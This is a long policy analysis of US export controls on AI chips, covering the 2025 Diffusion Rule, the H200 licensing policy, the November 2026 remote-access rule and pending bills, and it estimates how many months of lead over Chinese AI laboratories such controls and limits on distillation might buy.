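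BIS measures a whole data centre by adding up the TPP of its chips. This total reflects only their peak arithmetic performance, not their memory or how well they are connected.

### Rationing chips by country

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the problem behind it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. He said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and Patel thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

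BIS added in the rule, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries to which exports needed no licence. But it also wanted foreigners to use American AI, and expected American developers to need some large data centres abroad. It therefore required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted the exports that worried it least.

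The exemptions depended on which of three tiers a country belonged to. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model. BIS kept its policy of refusing nearly all licence applications for China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia, was in a middle tier with a limited supply of chips.

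A customer in the middle tier could get chips in three ways. The simplest was a small order of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, which needed no licence. BIS considered such quantities far too small to train the most advanced models, so it did not make universities and ordinary businesses apply for licences to buy them.

Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national limit totalling 790,000,000 TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, through the end of 2027. BIS wanted to keep big clusters out of places where chips might leak to China. A government that promised to protect the chips could have its country's limit raised to up to twice the original amount.

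The rule allowed much larger quantities for data-centre operators that passed a security review, which gave companies a reason to improve their security. An approved operator from the middle tier could have installed the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in a given country in early 2025, rising to 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to preserve a lead over most of the world by keeping each operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest training clusters.

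Operators from allied countries could get a single approval for data centres around the world, but they could place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

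### A control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, because limiting chips does little good if someone can steal the finished model. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes this threshold as applying worldwide. The hypothetical trillion-weight model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have been just large enough to need a licence. BIS intended to approve most applications for allied countries and refuse most others, because a thief who copies the file can send it anywhere at once.

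The control applied to a model's weights but not to use of the model, so a Brazilian bank could still send questions over the internet to a model stored in Virginia. BIS also exempted open weights. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to store a closed model in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese army.

### Why BIS never enforced the rule

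Many friendly governments disliked being in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and Poland, Israel, Switzerland and India were not. The European Commission protested that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. The limits would hardly have affected a small country with modest plans, but a government hoping to host a major AI data centre would have needed either an approved operator or Washington's goodwill.

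Nvidia objected on more commercial grounds, saying the rule would control sales worldwide, including sales of technology already found in gaming computers, and would make American companies less competitive without making the country safer. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the rule was meant to stop leaks to China and did restrict many sales that had nothing to do with China.

The Trump administration agreed with the critics. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, and that renting out compute to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use.

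A red flag requires an exporter to ask questions, but the warning set no general limit on renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS finally issued a replacement for the rule it had discarded. The title continues a comparison made eighteen months earlier, of BIS to a housemate who throws out the old toaster before buying another.

### Selling the H200, with conditions

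In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within these limits, and AMD's MI325X is only just within them, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is too high.

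Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that product for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for American use, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Each chip model has its own cap, which stops rising once American customers move on to newer models.

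The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to avoid renting the chips to users prohibited under American law, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment, which makes it harder to pass off a stronger chip as an H200.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States for testing before they go to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on the way, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' branches in other countries, so Alibaba could hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou, but probably not in Singapore.

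The policy is still in force, but Nvidia has stopped using it. On 17 November 2026 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume. Beijing had already restricted imports.

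### Chinese-owned companies abroad

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some exporters asked whether the earlier requirement still applied.

Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

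The guidance specified who could receive chips but did not mention renting, so the same subsidiary could apparently still use thousands of H100s as long as a Malaysian company owned them.

### The rule on rented compute

BIS addressed chip rental on 16 November 2026 in an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule took effect three days later, though BIS is accepting comments until January. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual statement points to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

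Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, after a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages of regulation in a few days, and exporters had been expecting a similar rule.

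The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide each application case by case. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

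A data centre can thus rent Chinese customers up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review's lawyers calculate that 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are enough to trigger it.

A Chinese laboratory with 757 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need more than 12 years to train the trillion-weight model that 100,000 H100s could train in five weeks. It could run that model, however, and produce at best about 150 answers of 750 words every second. The limit therefore rules out frontier training on a single rented site but allows small training runs and a modest commercial service.

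WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the 2025 allowance applied to any customer in the middle tier, while the 2026 limit counts only compute for customers from embargoed countries. A Polish company that wants 100,000 H100s to serve European hospitals now needs no licence under the remote-access provision. In 2025 the same purchase would have been twice Poland's national limit, which applied unless the buyer was an approved operator.

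### Looking behind the customer

The drafters anticipated several ways to evade the limit. A Chinese laboratory might, for example, rent 700 chips from each of 20 data centres and stay below the limit at every one. BIS therefore adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one, even if only the internet connects them. If a laboratory trained a single model at 20 sites, they would almost certainly count as linked, because they would need to communicate constantly. Unconnected sites that each answered users' questions might not count.

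A Chinese company might also try to rent compute through a company that does not look Chinese. The rule classifies subsidiaries by their ultimate parent, as the older controls do. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they use the compute to train or supply models for a Chinese company. Compute that a Singaporean start-up rented to train a model for a Beijing laboratory would count towards the limit.

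The exporter has to find all this out, so a server maker that used to check its buyer must now check its buyer's customers too. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS expects sellers to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.

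The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it is American-owned. The rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in a data centre in Virginia, because those chips have never been exported.

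### The exemption and the deadline

Data centres may supply unlimited compute to Chinese companies for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, videos and other existing content. Online shops and social media companies run these systems on a very large scale. The exemption does not cover systems that generate any text, images, audio, video or software. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

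Even this exemption is uncertain. Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule's introduction gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the rule's operative text. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

The same 90 days apply to every data centre that was already renting a "significant" volume of compute to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Counting from 19 November, these operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future access to American chips. The rule does not define "significant", but lawyers at WilmerHale and A&O Shearman suspect it means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Chips already in transit on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according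 to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### Five countries, and chips that China designs

A separate part of the rule addresses smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. According to an article in the National Law Review, the four Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest.

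Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction. Microsoft can expand in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates with Washington when reviewing an application, so governments have a reason to police their data centres. The Commerce Department can add more countries to the list.

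In July 2026 BIS loosened the rules for the United Arab Emirates, allowing its government and selected companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to match its domestic investments with investments in American data centres. Other buyers in the country still need a licence.

A third route is for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory such as TSMC to make it. Factories already had to presume that any advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could prove that it wasn't, and the new rule removes some of the ways to prove this. A factory also needs a licence to ship such a chip anywhere, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorised", a status that depends partly on where it is headquartered. This may inconvenience designers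 with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify as "authorised", and predicts immediate disruption for any that BIS has not individually approved.

### A disputed claim of authority

American export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip receives none of these. In earlier advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the regulations it administers. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it did not think they already covered it.

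The rule is meant to avoid this difficulty by regulating the hardware. BIS may attach conditions to a chip it allows abroad, including conditions on its use. This argument looks strong for chips that have not yet shipped. It is weaker for a foreign data centre that lawfully bought its chips years ago, because the chips stay where they are and only the customers change. The rule requires such operators to get a licence but, as WilmerHale observes, does not identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

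BIS also says that some renting has been illegal since 2023. In its interpretation, the older control on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company already applied if that company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of a data centre's compute. BIS invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

The old and new tests catch different cases. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, only the old control applies, because the company uses 60 percent of the centre's compute but only 9.5 million TPP. If it rents 1,000 H100s out of 100,000, only the new control applies, because it uses 1 percent of the compute but 15.8 million TPP. National Law Review's lawyers found the claim about the past surprising, and many operators in South-East Asia presumably did too, since nobody had enforced the control this way.

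### From rationing countries to screening customers

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, national limits, special approvals for data-centre operators and control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a controlled chip from Taiwan remains under American jurisdiction even after a foreign company builds it into a server. BIS also kept older licence requirements for most of the Middle East and some other regions, though it presumes that it will approve those applications.

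| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters of advanced chips to any country, except for allied buyers, small orders and approved operators | Exporters and data-centre operators that supply enough compute to companies from China or other embargoed countries; exporters to buyers without American headquarters in five named countries |
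| What triggers it | The destination, with a limit of about 49,900 H100s for most countries | The user, with a limit of 757 H100s for embargoed customers at one data centre or a linked group; the destination, for the five countries |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | No specific control |
| What stays open | Online use of American models, open weights, and orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year | Sales to most countries for other customers, smaller rentals, recommender systems, and data centres in the United States |

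National limits on chip imports are fairly easy to check because customs records show roughly how many chips a country has imported, but they restrict Polish hospitals as well as Chinese laboratories. The 2026 rule leaves most of those hospitals unrestricted, but it depends on knowing who is behind every large customer of every foreign data centre, and a company can quickly change its ownership on paper.

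### Bills in Congress

Congress had three related bills before it in 2026. Any that do not become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over cloud access to chips, which would remove much of the doubt about the November rule. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale reviewed the rule.

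The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would require exporters to build a means of verifying location into advanced chips, so that a server sold to Thailand could not be moved to Shenzhen unnoticed. Location verification would not show who was renting the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade body, opposed the bill in March. SIA (2026) objected to compulsory features that are untested and may not be feasible, and warned that they could make foreign customers trust American chips less.

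The MATCH Act would press allied countries that produce chipmaking machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt export controls as strict as the American ones. The aim is to prevent Chinese factories from buying Dutch or Japanese versions of the machines that American companies are barred from selling them.

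## How many months of lead the restrictions buy

The case for restricting China rests on the assumption that less Chinese compute means a longer American lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has tried to estimate how much longer, using a method described in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models' abilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5. IFP assumes that abilities will keep rising with compute at the historical rate, and it relies on scarce evidence about distillation, such as DeepSeek's experiments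 with its R1 model.

A simple formula shows what these figures imply. It is an illustration, not IFP's own model. Suppose every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and

lead before copying = 3.25 × log₂(*R*)

where *R* is American compute divided by Chinese compute. On this scale, the 6.5 months that China gains from distillation equal two doublings. That agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

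A laboratory with less compute can do later what its rival does now, so a ratio of compute can be converted into a delay. Each year a laboratory gets more chips, and better algorithms let each chip do more. If the two together double its effective compute every 3.25 months, a laboratory with half as much as its rival is 3.25 months behind. That pace is almost 13-fold a year, which is fast but believable. Amodei estimates that new ideas make a given ability four times cheaper each year, which would account for part of the growth, and tripling the number of chips would account for most of the rest. If progress sped up in both countries, the same ratio would give a shorter lead.

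### The lead in published models

IFP's 6.5 months is close to what other researchers observe. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk puts the true lead about two months higher because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out.

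Other measures of the gap moved in both directions during 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had reported that the gap could grow to nine months. On an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models, so the index overstates how much ground they lost.

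The American lead is better measured in months than in percentages, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close and a large one can disappear with the next release. Stanford's finding, reported by MeriTalk, that the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 therefore doesn't show that the two countries are nearly tied. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. Researchers can measure this by looking back to when an American model first matched today's best Chinese one, or by waiting to see when China matches today's best American one. Only the backward-looking gap can be measured now, but the forward-looking gap matters more for policy and would be the longer of the two if the new restrictions worked.

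### What closing the leaks would add

China gets much of its compute from rented and smuggled chips. According to IFP figures in the Hindustan Times, remote access provides nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips another fifth. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried the training data in suitcases, each packed with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model. In another case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on their chips with those of an invented brand.

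Suppose Washington closed both routes completely and China found no substitute. The two make up about 45 percent of the supply, so China would keep 55 percent and the ratio would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. That is 0.86 of a doubling:

3.25 × 0.86 ≈ 2.8 months

The lead before copying would grow from 13 months to just under 16. Ending remote access alone would add only about 1.3 months.

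ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a much larger figure. It estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute good enough for frontier training, because they sit in larger clusters than domestic chips. Under the formula, losing that third would add 1.9 months to the US lead, still far less than six.

Part of the difference may arise because ChinaTalk measures months of "compute lead". IFP expects China's total compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. At that rate, China would need about five months to replace a lost fifth of its supply and about nine to replace a lost third. But its labs would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, so losing six months of chip growth would set their progress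 back by less than six months.

Under the same forecast, the November rule would matter more for 2027 than for 2026. IFP expected rented compute to rise from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, or almost a third of the total. All American-designed chips, including those that China buys legally, would make up about 65 percent of it. If China lost all of them, the formula would give an extra 4.9 months of lead.

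All these figures assume that the controls work perfectly. Some evidence suggests that enforcement can help. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. But substitutes exist. Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, and the Hindustan Times mentions middlemen who could lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan and a large number of H200s said to be in Hong Kong. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

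### Where the formula could fail

Researchers disagree on the ratio that the formula starts from. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74 percent and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5. Those shares are almost the same as Segal's. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) puts the ratio at about 10, although it was written for IFP, the institute that arrived at 16. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) quotes another IFP researcher, who calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any.

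| Source | Ratio | What it describes | Lead before copying, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security, citing the Federal Reserve | 5.3 | High-end compute of each country, 2025 | 7.8 months |
| Fist and colleagues | 10 | Compute each country can use, August 2026 | 10.8 months |
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | 16 | Compute of the top laboratories, including rented chips | 13 months |
| IFP, as Expansión reports it | 31 | 2026 without exports or smuggling | 16.1 months |
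| Fist and colleagues | 100 or more | After much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines | 21.6 months or more |

If the Federal Reserve's ratio is right, compute alone predicts a lead of almost eight months. Epoch observes about the same lead, so there would be almost no difference left to attribute to distillation. The Federal Reserve's ratio is a year old and covers whole countries instead of leading laboratories, so a ratio of 16 is probably closer to what matters for frontier models. But IFP's estimate for distillation is no more reliable than its estimate for compute.

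Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. Epoch AI ran simulations based on indictments and press investigations, using evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of their resale in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it. If a third of that compute is smuggled and a quarter is rented, closing both routes would add 4.1 months of lead instead of 2.8.

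The value of a doubling is uncertain too. Fist and colleagues expect a rise in the ratio from 10 to well over 100 to add "several months", whereas the formula gives almost 11 months, so they may expect diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to expect increasing returns instead. Much of the measured improvement in software may come from a handful of algorithms that work better the more compute a laboratory has. A laboratory short of chips would then benefit less from the same ideas. Epoch warns that changing a few assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

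The formula also treats compute and distillation separately, although they affect each other. Fist and colleagues point out that a small model learns less from a very large one, so a laboratory that has to train smaller models gains less from copying. But Beijing could respond to a shortage by giving the remaining chips to one or two laboratories, in which case a national cut of 45 percent would barely affect China's best model.

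The controls would add nothing only if compute mattered much less than almost everyone in this debate believes. An extra lead of two to five months seems a reasonable estimate for well-enforced chip rules, and one or two months for the limit on renting alone. Much longer leads require more than closing the current leaks. Anthropic's scenario for 2028 has American models 12 to 24 months ahead. At a ratio of 16, ending distillation would be enough for a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead would take a ratio of nearly 170 and no distillation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* claims that closing every loophole for chips, models and chipmaking tools would give a lead of "years, not months", which is possible only in that extreme case.

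### What Chinese factories can make

The controls have limited China's production of AI compute more than its access to it. Fist and colleagues estimate that US and allied factories give the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute, but that its advantage in access is only tenfold. They attribute the smaller gap in access to approved sales of chips such as the H200, smuggling, cloud services, and foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies. By the formula, a fiftyfold advantage would give the United States 7.5 more months of lead than a tenfold one.

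Other estimates of Huawei's 2026 output are similar to or lower than the 4 percent of Nvidia's that Anthropic cites. Epoch puts Huawei's output below 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Feith, in a piece on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an IFP estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output. IFP counted American output as equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's as equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000.

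Huawei's chips are limited in both quality and quantity. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei had probably stalled at 7 nanometres, an older generation of manufacturing, while Nvidia's suppliers kept fitting more transistors into the same area. Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

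Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works, the Hindustan Times reports. 80,000 Hours says only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory. The rest use stockpiled memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

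The effect is visible in individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips.

Chinese executives confirm the shortage. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that it would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, thinks his company's shortage could worsen over the next two years. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if Moonshot lost all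 overseas compute. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5.

Such statements are weaker evidence than they look, since American companies also complain of shortages. Amazon, for example, says it cannot meet its customers' demand for compute in 2026 or 2027. Prices are better evidence. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay almost five times the price elsewhere if Huawei's chips were a good substitute.

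### How Chinese laboratories keep up

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the best evidence that restrictions fail. It immediately topped a coding leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general ability. By September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint US-UK assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. This matters because offensive cyber ability is one of the main reasons Washington wants a lead.

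K3 is also poor evidence that China can do without American chips, given the White House's claim that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concludes that China is staying six to eight months behind the United States while becoming more reliant on American technology. If the White House is right, K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do when it gets around the controls, and later models in the series will be a fairer test of the November rule.

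DeepSeek has gone further than most of its rivals in moving to Huawei's hardware. It is rewriting its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and TechNode reported in December 2026 that these already handled much of the live traffic for one of its models. But running a model is easier than training one, because each chip or small group of chips can answer users independently, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train a model it released in 2026.

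A shortage of chips can also encourage invention. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention saves memory by compressing the record a model keeps of the text it has already processed. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficiency. But a published method helps American laboratories too. If it makes both sides' chips twice as productive, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. Finding such methods also takes compute, so ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect the side with less of it to find them faster.

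Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a response to the controls in public data. They chose four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024: three export restrictions and the CHIPS and Science Act. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, made their own copies of software projects in the weeks around each event. They compared Chinese with American developers, and projects related to language models with other projects.

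After the events, Chinese developers made 0.143 more copies per language-model project per week, compared with 0.012 more for American developers. The difference was largest around the export controls. The researchers also found that China's output of papers on compression, efficient training and similar subjects grew relative to America's after the October 2022 controls. They interpret both results as a shift towards open models that developers can run and adapt on their own hardware.

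The study is less informative about the American lead. An extra 0.143 copies per project each week is one more copy for every seven projects, and copying a project doesn't mean improving it. The researchers didn't know where the developers were, so they assigned activity up to hour 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If they used GitHub's standard clock, the Chinese hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. The comparison of papers uses raw counts, so it would show an increase even if Chinese AI research had grown in every field. The findings make it plausible that controls encouraged China's open models and its research on efficiency, but they don't show that this made up for the missing chips.

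### Distillation is a separate leak

Chinese laboratories could still copy American models if they lost every rented chip, because distillation needs only access to the models' answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models in campaigns the agencies called aggressive, malicious and targeted. That month Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

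Copying is attractive because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from what works, takes so much compute. American companies now spend more than half their compute on it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one distillation experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. However, DeepSeek owned both models, and a small model has much more to learn from a strong one than a model near the frontier does.

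Researchers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently that a cycle of copying and releasing is a better explanation than independent work. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese researchers learned from American work in other ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, job changes, public information and the encouragement of knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

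*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, is more sceptical. The researcher says that laboratories mostly use the copied data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. Chinese laboratories could hire experts to write similar data, but copying is much cheaper. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

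Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August IFP report, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The report gives about seven months, which it attributes to an American industry estimate. These figures agree with IFP's 6.5 months, but they come from a small circle of people who favour restrictions and from companies that want protection from copying. The true figure could easily be three months or nine. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following the United States is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because Chinese laboratories can also wait for the price of training data and practice environments to fall.

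American companies have started to close this leak themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning helps least with programming, because the copier can still see which files the model edits and which commands it runs, and can test whether the resulting code works.

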